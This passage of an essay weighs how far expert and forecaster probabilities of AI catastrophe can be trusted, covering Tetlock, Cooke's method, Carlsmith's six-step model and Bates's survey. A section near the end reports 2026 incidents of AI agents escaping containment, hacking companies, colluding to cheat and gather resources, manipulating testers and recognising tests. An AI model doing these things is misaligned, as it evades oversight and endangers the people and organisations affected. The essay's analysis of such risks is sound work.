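The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Accuracy depended little on political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information, and more on style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling the less accurate experts hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, and the more accurate ones foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily.

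Many people concluded that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins concludes more mildly that the experts were bad but others were worse. The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. A test that leaves out everything specialists agree on hides much of what they know, and a random guesser looks better when someone else has already narrowed the possibilities to a few sensible ones.

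Another economist, John Cochrane, raised a different objection in reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He argued that economists mostly try to predict what a policy would change, such as how much a tax would reduce work, rather than what will happen next quarter. He thought hedgehogs with one good theory were better at this, and gave Milton Friedman's prediction of stagflation as an example. Many claims about AI risk also predict the effects of an action, for example that if developers build a certain sort of system, it will resist control. Forecasting elections and oil prices well doesn't directly test whether someone understands how such a system would behave.

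Tetlock's main study did not look far enough ahead to show whether anyone can forecast decades out. But he had separately asked a few longer-range questions, and the 25-year ones became fully resolvable in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (on the scale from 0 to 1). Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage when predicting secessions and border changes, scoring 0.097 against the others' 0.092.

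Only 13 people answered the 1988 questions and 34 answered the 1997 ones, and they rushed through them. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding anything nearer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and about 65% of all answers were zeros. Someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of getting the bomb gave the same answer as someone who thought it had a 0.01% chance. The answers therefore hide the differences that matter most in arguments about rare catastrophes.

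### The tournaments

Tetlock's experts had no particular reason to try hard, since nobody would know who had won. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a competition. Five university teams recruited forecasters and tried to produce the most accurate probabilities for the same questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012.

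Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. It began with 2,246 volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree and 83% of whom were men. The researchers randomly assigned some to a 45-minute course on probability, whose lessons included looking for reference classes. They also assigned some to work in teams and others to work alone. After the first year they put the top 60 people, about 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

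Training and teamwork both helped, and the superforecasters beat everyone else by a wide margin. On a Brier scale from 0 (best) to 2, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week of a question, and the superforecasters averaged 0.25. By the final week, when the news had made many answers clearer, the scores were 0.26 and 0.07. The project's best formulas for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the other university teams by 40%.

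The superforecasters kept their lead in the second year, although some experts whom the project consulted had expected the "lucky 'supers'" to fall back towards the average. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked at more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and also found that skill was surprisingly consistent. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that success in political forecasting is all luck. It is less clear how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent and how much from working in teams with other very good forecasters, or even from being told they were super.

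A popular claim about the tournament is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, found that this misreads the original comparison, which set a prediction market for analysts against the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts from a much wider group than the superforecasters. When ordinary forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, while a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

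The tournament gave a practical answer to people who say that unique events can't have probabilities. Berlusconi could leave office in 2011 only once, but a forecaster who makes hundreds of such predictions creates a reference class made up of all the times they said 70%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that, on some views, every event is unique in some way, and whether it looks unique depends on the class we put it in. Scoring many one-off predictions together produces a frequency, but it measures how often the forecaster is right rather than how often the event happens.

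That frequency applies only to questions like those in the test. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never much more than a year. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Most of the disagreement between p(doom) estimates of 0.1% and 10% concerns probabilities below that range and events further away than the tournament covered. Older forecasts offer little help with the longer horizon. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* mainly found that people usually stated them too vaguely, or without any probability, so they can't be scored now.

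### Scoring a panel on questions with known answers

A government that asks a dozen specialists whether a dam will fail has to decide whom to believe, and it can't run a four-year tournament first to find out. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed a solution in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In his "classical model" of expert elicitation, analysts first ask the specialists "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers the analysts know and the specialists don't. The analysts then give more weight to the specialists who did best.

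For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analysts measure the mismatch between these expected shares, p, and the shares observed on the seed questions, s, by adding up s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four ranges.

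They multiply the mismatch by twice the number of seed questions and look up the result in a standard table for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

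An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so analysts also calculate an information score, which rewards narrower ranges. They set a plausible range for each quantity and find the share of it, r, that falls in each of the expert's four sections. They then add up p × ln(p ÷ r) across the sections, where p is the probability the expert gave each section, and average the totals over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and analysts normally give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

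Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. Expert A's 5%-to-95% ranges cover 30% of the plausible range, B's cover 5%, and C's cover 12%. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three centre their answers in the plausible range, and the calibration cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | Number of true answers in each section | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 57% |
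| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.38 | 0.004 | 0% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 43% |

B's ranges are the most precise, but B gets no weight because six of the ten true answers fell outside them. The analysts then ask their real question, which is how likely the dam is to fail this century. A says 20%, B says 1% and C says 5%. With these weights, the panel's answer is about 13.5%, compared with 8.7% if all three experts counted equally.

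The example also shows that luck can change the weights a lot when there are so few questions. A and C differ by one answer out of ten, yet A's calibration score is more than twice C's. One can also doubt whether a specialist who knows the strength of existing dams can predict well a failure that nobody has seen.

Researchers have disputed whether the weights are worth the trouble since at least 2008. Weights tested on the same seed questions used to set them will nearly always look good. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, therefore removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and checked how well the panel predicted the missing answer. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he applied this test to 14 past studies and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that the test was biased against his model. Removing a question that an expert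 got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to that question.

Later researchers held back larger groups of questions for testing. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance of Cooke's classical model*, did this for nearly all the studies then available and found that Cooke's weights were significantly better than equal ones. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights did better than equal ones in 26 of 33 recent studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

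But "better" here means a higher product of calibration and information. Colson and Cooke found that, on the questions they had held back, the weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but scored higher because they were about twice as informative. That trade is reasonable for someone who needs a usable range, but worse for someone who mainly fears that the truth will be more extreme than the panel allowed.

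### Ice sheets

Melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica is a good test of how far scoring persuades other scientists, because the physical models were poor and coastal planners still needed numbers. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, omitted possible rapid changes in ice flow from its sea-level projections. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, used Cooke's method to fill that gap. Their panel's middle estimate was that the ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, and the panel gave a 5% chance of more than 84 cm.

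Two Dutch climate scientists, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, objected in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (2015) that Bamber and Aspinall had said little about how strongly the experts disagreed. They did not object to asking experts. When they reanalysed the same answers with a method that showed the disagreement, the high-end figure fell from 84 cm to 53 cm, with a spread of 38 to 77 cm. They also showed that the 84 cm figure depended partly on assumptions that no expert had made about the shape of the probability curve.

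The same answers can give very different results depending on how they are combined. Suppose one expert sees a 5% chance of more than 30 cm, and another sees a 5% chance of more than 150 cm. The midpoint of their high-end figures is 90 cm. If we average their probabilities instead, the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded is higher, perhaps 130 cm. The first expert thinks anything that high is practically impossible, so the average is 5% where the second expert sees a 10% chance. Averaging probabilities therefore keeps a worried minority's fears in the tail, while taking a middle opinion removes most of them.

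Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended their approach in a 2016 commentary in the same journal, *Climatic Change*. They argued that methods that average the experts' values tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and that analysts can check this on questions with known answers. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disagreement, since a reader who sees only 84 cm can't tell whether all the experts were moderately worried or a few were very worried.

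Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). For a world 5°C warmer, they found at least a 5% chance that total sea-level rise would exceed two metres by 2100. The IPCC drew on this work in 2021, but only for a separate set of projections that it labelled "low confidence". The experts' scores were enough to get their estimates into the report, but the IPCC did not treat them as equal to results from physical models.

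### Can a probability for one event be a mistake?

All these scoring schemes assume that people can be wrong about the probability of a single event. In the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer questioned that assumption in a dispute with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who were famous for showing that people make systematic errors about probability.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy, is outspoken, and cares deeply about discrimination. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), they asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

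Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to make cognitive illusions disappear*, replied that this broke no rule that all statisticians accept. For a strict frequentist, "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning because Linda is one person, so no answer about it can violate probability theory. He made the same point about overconfidence. If people say they are 80% sure of each answer in a quiz and get 65% right, a frequentist has no grounds to call their confidence in any one answer an error.

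Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the reality of cognitive illusions* that we may not be able to put a definite number on one person's chance of dying, but that person is surely less likely to die within a week than within a year. They argued that most people would call this comparison true rather than meaningless. The argument seems decisive against the strongest version of Gigerenzer's claim. We can tell that the Linda answers are wrong without knowing how likely either possibility is, because we know that one includes the other.

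Gigerenzer's experimental work was more convincing. He thought people reason better about counts than about probabilities. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, the share of people making the error fell from about 90% to about 20%. In *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems like this one: 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive anyway. What is the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer? Only 16% of answers followed Bayes' theorem. They then put the same facts as counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with 95 of the 990 healthy women. The answer, 8 out of 103 or about 8%, is fairly easy to see in this form, and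 the share of correct answers rose to 46%.

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that they had found the effect themselves in 1983. In a question about heart attacks among 100 men, 65% of people made the conjunction error when asked for percentages, and 25% did when asked for numbers of men. But Kahneman and Tversky denied that counting makes the errors disappear. They had asked some people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and others how many have "n" as the sixth letter. The typical guesses were about 13 and 5, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Counting helps when people can see both categories side by side and notice that one contains the other.

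A doctor can replace a probability with a count because there are thousands of patients. No one can do this for human extinction, but anyone can still check a person's extinction estimates for consistency, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the answers about Linda.

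## Why do some communities accept a reasoned degree of belief as enough?

Rationalists and effective altruists had been giving probabilities of human extinction for more than a decade before the wider public noticed in September 2026. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. The two groups overlap heavily, and most people in both hold some version of the degree-of-belief view, so they accept careful reasoning from the evidence as enough to support a probability.

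Rationalists learned to accept reasoned degrees of belief mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. From 2006 to 2009 he wrote several hundred blog posts, now known as the Sequences, which presented Bayes' theorem as a standard for everyday thinking. One of them, "0 and 1 Are Not Probabilities", warns readers never to be completely certain. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, the forum where rationalists have done much of their arguing since.

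Effective altruists began by comparing charities. A donor choosing between a proven malaria programme and a long-shot research project has to multiply the good each could do by its chance of success, even if the research has no precedent. Effective altruists later used the same method for catastrophes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of the movement, estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century.

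Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied these circles in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge, and identify four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and takes a job building language models, then realises how much the same community shapes what industry and government think about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn of a monoculture in a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

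The community also teaches estimation. In *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, the researcher Katja Grace explained how she reached her own estimate. Listeners most often told her that the talk made them feel they could think about the question themselves rather than defer to others. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its probability of an AI catastrophe. FTX went bankrupt within months, and the fund dissolved.

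A close-knit community can still be right. Ahmed and colleagues also did not examine rival communities in depth, so their study can't show whether sceptics form their views more independently.

People who accept a reasoned degree of belief as enough can still arrive at different numbers. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, puts the risk at a few percent and mentions a philosopher who puts it at about 30%. One reader replied with a guess of one in ten million over the next ten years, starting from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. These figures cover different periods, but the writer, the philosopher and the reader all put a probability on an event that has never happened.

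### Bets and decisions

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability because anyone who breaks those rules will accept bets that are certain to lose money.

Suppose Ana gives a 30% chance that a leading AI company will halt all training by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance that one will do so by the end of 2030. She should then regard $3 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it happens by the end of 2028, and $2 as a fair price for one that pays $10 if it happens by the end of 2030. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket for $3 and buys the second from her for $2, which leaves her $1 down.

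If a company halts by 2028, Ana collects $10 on one ticket and pays out $10 on the other, so she is still down $1. If it halts in 2029 or 2030, she pays out $10 and collects nothing, and loses $11 in total. If no company halts, she is down $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey the rules of probability.

This is a good reason to be consistent, but it does little to support any particular estimate of AI risk. The argument also assumes that Ana will buy and sell at the same price. If she would pay at most 10 cents for a $10 ticket and would sell one only for $3 or more, she can turn down every price in between, and the bookmaker can't trap her. So the argument doesn't rule out answering "somewhere between 1% and 30%". *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues more broadly that none of the theorems Yudkowsky relies on fully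 covers reasoning as complex as Einstein's, and that these theorems often allow non-Bayesian reasoning to be correct.

People who refuse to bet still have to act. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth buying only if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A firm that understands this and declines is acting as though the chance were lower. By the same logic, a government that does nothing about AI is treating the risk as small, even if no official names a figure. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks declining to estimate is neutral. But the firm's choice shows at most that it puts the chance below 1%, and it may have declined because it doubted the safeguard would work.

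Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that good decisions don't need probabilities. People should propose ideas, criticise them for as long as the importance of the decision warrants, and choose the one that survives best. Many committees work roughly this way. The method helps less when time runs out and two ideas remain, because someone then has to judge how likely each remaining objection is to matter. As a compromise, a commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* suggests telling decision-makers what would halve the risk without giving the starting figure. That works well for ranking policies, but it can't show how much to spend on the best one, because halving a 20% risk is worth far more than halving a one-in-a-million risk.

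### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* is probably the most accessible case for the community's practice. He imagines experts who conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. "Very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto by then, or reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. Percentages distinguish these cases, and Alexander thinks banning them would only make people less clear. People often use the numbers more loosely than this. According to Valentine, rationalists who give a 20% chance that AI kills everyone mean something like "unlikely but far from impossible".

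Alexander also denies that a probability has to convey how much the speaker knows. He assigns a 50% probability to heads for a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

Two people can give the same probability for a single forecast and still respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both start at 50% for heads, and the coin then lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who knows the coin is fair still gives 50% for the next toss, while someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely now gives 11 in 12, or about 92%, by Laplace's rule. Similarly, someone who hears only "10%" for human extinction from AI can't tell whether the number rests on solid knowledge or on an assumption made in ignorance,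 or how far next year's news should move it.

Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Their probabilities are well calibrated and close to those of other good forecasters, and an oil trader who relied on them would do better than one who used other numbers. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event. For critics who object to the word "probability", he offers "shmrobability" instead, and he puts his own shmrobability that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

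Some of these properties are missing for AI, though. Nobody can check whether extinction forecasts come true at the stated rate, and good forecasters still disagree. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that his own group, Samotsvety, expects AI to transform the world more than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. The "special number" argument therefore supports giving probabilities for one-off events in general, but it doesn't show that anyone's 20% for extinction is special.

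Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections. He says that someone who knew nothing should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Critics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reply that AI has no suitable reference class. The 50% also depends on how a person lists the possibilities. Someone who knew nothing and divided the probability evenly among "extinction", "lasting harm" and "no lasting harm" would give extinction 33%.

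Alexander argues that a probability points to the reasoning behind it, in answer to the charge that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Someone who hears that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, for example, can read Bengio's arguments. How much this helps depends on how clearly the arguments lead to the number.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made that link unusually clear in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

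0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked 42 people interested in AI risk about nearly the same steps. Bates's version has no deadline, assumes that someone invents human-level AI, and adds a step to exclude disasters in which people deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task. Fourteen respondents described themselves as full or marginal experts.

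| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Bates's respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | assumed | assumed |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
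| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | not a step | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| Some systems get the chance to do great damage, and in Carlsmith's version seek power and do it | 65% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

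Without the first step, Carlsmith's figure would be 7.9%, which is easier to compare with Bates's columns. The widest gaps are over how hard it is to build safe systems and whether a failure would grow until humanity lost control. Bates's self-described experts differ from the other respondents mainly on the second question. Bates suspects that this is a selection effect, because people who don't find AI worrying are unlikely to put in the time to become experts on its risks.

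Carlsmith later raised his estimate from about 5% to about 10%, and Bates could find no account of which steps had changed. In 2023 Carlsmith published superforecasters' probability estimates for his premises, which Good Judgment had collected. Their median probability of catastrophe by 2070 was about 1%.

Since the steps were the same, the superforecasters' lower figure can't come from a different picture of how the disaster would unfold. Small differences at each step are enough to produce a gap this large. Someone who put each of Carlsmith's six probabilities about a quarter lower, for instance 61% where he said 80%, would end up with a fifth of his overall probability. Breaking the question into steps shows people where they disagree, but their final answers can still be far apart.

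Some people object to the multiplication itself. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, and although one surprise doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, Yudkowsky used it to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is evidently strong and should be a favourite at the sixth, but people forget to raise their estimates for the later hurdles. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%, and they overlook routes to the outcome that skip a step. When people make these mistakes, adding more steps can make almost any outcome look improbable.

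Defenders of multiplying the probabilities of each step can reply that the method does not always give a low answer, since six steps at 95% each give 74%. It can even exaggerate the danger if the analyst lists the conditions for survival instead of the steps to disaster. If humanity needs six things to go right and each has a 65% chance, the probability of disaster is over 92%.

Even careful people find it difficult to adjust for earlier steps. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail. Someone with no information might give each layer a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, which makes the risk 6.25%. But two of the layers are alignment and oversight, and alignment is one way of keeping AI under control. If it has failed, the estimated chance that the remaining kinds of oversight will work should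 be below 50%. Rasmussen's team faced the same problem when it had to decide whether three control rods would fail independently.

Bates's survey offers a rough test of the charge, because respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Their average direct estimate was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but the direct estimates are only about 1.2 and 1.3 times as high, which explains very little of a hundredfold disagreement.

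Even that may overstate the bias, because Bates multiplied the average answers for each step. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but multiplying their average answers gives 25%. If people who worry about one step also tend to worry about the others, this method would produce some gap even if nobody reasoned badly. But people who answered both kinds of question in one survey may have adjusted their answers to match, which would hide a real bias.

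### Average risk and typical risk

Bates's main argument is about uncertainty at each step. An honest person might say that alignment could turn out to be fairly easy or nearly impossible. Bates therefore replaces each single probability with a range of possible values, draws one value for each step at random, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

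Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 95% or 25%. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives an average risk of 4.7%. But a typical draw of the six values has three high and three low, and their product is 1.3%. In one draw out of 64, all six values are high and the risk is 74%. The 11% of draws with at least five high values account for more than 60% of the average risk.

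A single low value is enough to make the whole product small, so low-risk worlds outnumber high-risk ones. Bates's best estimate was about 1.6%, and Bates concluded that the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%. The Future Fund's central figure was 15%, and it had given 3% as an example of an answer that would greatly change its plans.

The median indicates what sort of world we probably live in, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention usually needs the mean, because a small chance of living in a very dangerous world is a large part of what they are paying to avoid. Spreading out the uncertainty leaves the mean risk at 18.7% if the draws are independent and each step keeps the mean that Bates's respondents gave it. Because the mean is fixed here, wider uncertainty lowers the median, whereas in the reactor example the median was fixed and wider uncertainty raised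 the mean.

Bates does not treat 1.6% as negligible, and compares it to being asked to donate bone marrow to a stranger at a 1.6% risk of dying. The essay recommends more research into which kind of world we live in, starting with whether alignment is easy. Using the result to guide research seems better than quoting 1.6% as the answer.

The calculation also depends on the draws being independent. In the six-step example, suppose one unknown fact about AI makes all six values high or all six low. The risk is then either 74% or close to zero, with equal chances, and the average rises from 4.7% to about 37%. Something like this is plausible, since an AI system that is very hard to align may also be very hard to contain. Bates acknowledges that the result holds only under quite specific assumptions about how the steps fit together.

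### Evidence that fits both futures

Bayesians often expect evidence to bring people with different priors together, but some doubt that this will happen with AI. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would also be unprecedented in human history, but astronomers agree on the physics. Each new measurement of its orbit would be much more probable on some paths than on others, so their estimates would soon converge. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. A theory on which advanced AI eventually turns on its makers and a theory on which companies and governments keep it under control may both predict the world we see today. The likelihood ratio between them is then close to 1, so by Bayes' theorem the evidence barely changes anyone's beliefs. On this argument, a precise p(doom) mostly reflects the theory a person started with.

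The engineer and the economist from the earlier example, who started at 20% and 0.1%, could take a long time to converge. If each new piece of evidence is only 1% more probable if the dangerous theory is true than if it is false, the economist would need about 555 independent pieces to reach the engineer's starting point. The two may also interpret the same news in opposite ways. Suppose an AI model finds thousands of software flaws. The engineer sees a dangerous new ability and doubles the odds of catastrophe, while the economist sees a tool for defenders and halves them. This widens the ratio between their odds from about 250 to about 1,000.

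The evidence may still be useful. People who argue about AI risk are also arguing about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is plenty to learn about all three. Whether any of this evidence helps distinguish the two futures has to be checked case by case, and the past year has provided some cases.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, lists several incidents. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and reached the internet. In July they began hacking other companies. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. In a similar incident, an Anthropic model manipulated people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

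These incidents are evidence for two of Carlsmith's steps. They make it much harder to doubt that companies can build AI that plans and acts strategically. They also make it more likely that such systems will seek power in harmful ways, although Carlsmith's version of that step requires about a trillion dollars of damage, and no incident so far has come close. If both steps became certain and the others stayed the same, his original estimate of 5% would rise to about 12%.

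The incidents are also some evidence that safe systems are hard to build. The companies were trying to prevent this behaviour, and their failure is more likely if the problem is hard. Someone who thinks failure is twice as likely if the problem is hard as if it isn't should raise Carlsmith's 40% for this step to 57%, which would bring the total to about 17%.

They are much weaker evidence about whether such behaviour could grow until humanity permanently lost power. Today's agents have not done this, but optimists and pessimists would both have predicted that at current levels of ability. In later tests, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that developers can fix such problems. But the newer models also identified the situation as a test more often,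 so it is still unclear how they would behave outside one. The claim that evidence can't separate the two futures is therefore too strong for the earlier steps, but it looks about right for the loss of control that matters most.

A practical remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on how a future observation would change the odds. If the engineer and the economist both say beforehand that a certain test result would double the odds of catastrophe, neither can explain the result away later.

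The degree-of-belief view also limits how much people can expect their own estimates to rise. If Ana puts the risk at 1% today, she can't consistently think there is a 20% chance that she will later put it at 10%, because that chance alone implies a current estimate of at least 2%. Carlsmith generalizes that nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their estimate later doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold. He wrote this after many people who had been calm about AI became much more worried on trying GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. If they had already expected AI to become that good, seeing it should not have alarmed them so much. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to grow calmer over time, and Carlsmith takes steadily growing worry as a sign that something was wrong with the original estimate.

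### A newcomer's estimate

In 2026 the mathematician Gowers set out to decide how worried he should be about AI. Jacob Tsimerman, who had given up mathematical research immediately after winning a Fields Medal, had asked him to advise a new institute that would apply mathematics to AI safety. Until then, Gowers had worried more about climate change. He admits he had avoided thinking about AI risk partly because he feared where it might lead. He wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did not make a big effort to reduce it. Wanting to avoid such duties can lower a person's estimate, just as belonging to a worried community can raise it.

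Gowers once argued that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. He made this case to Yudkowsky in an unreleased three-hour conversation recorded in January 2025. He now describes most of his old objections as "layer-1" arguments, the kind that occur to people first and that others answered long ago. Another mathematician who had moved into AI safety gave him Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book at a conference dinner, and he read it within a day.

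He was moved partly because many very intelligent people disagreed with him and had thought about the question more than he had. On the degree-of-belief view, their disagreement is legitimate evidence, but how much it should count depends on how they formed their opinions. Suppose one thoughtful person's alarm is twice as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. Ten people who became alarmed independently would multiply the odds of danger by 1,024, but ten who had all simply accepted the same book's argument would only double them. The real figure must lie in between, and the close-knit networks that Ahmed and colleagues describe make it hard for a newcomer to tell where.

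## Why do others reject a probability with no frequencies behind it?

Gowers was deciding what to do with his own time, so he could give other people's alarm as much weight as he liked. But a government that restricts what companies may build has to justify the restrictions to people who don't share the alarm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no existing estimate of extinction risk is good enough to provide that justification.

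They first argue that a probability has no authority of its own. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before taking it seriously. They then consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective judgement.

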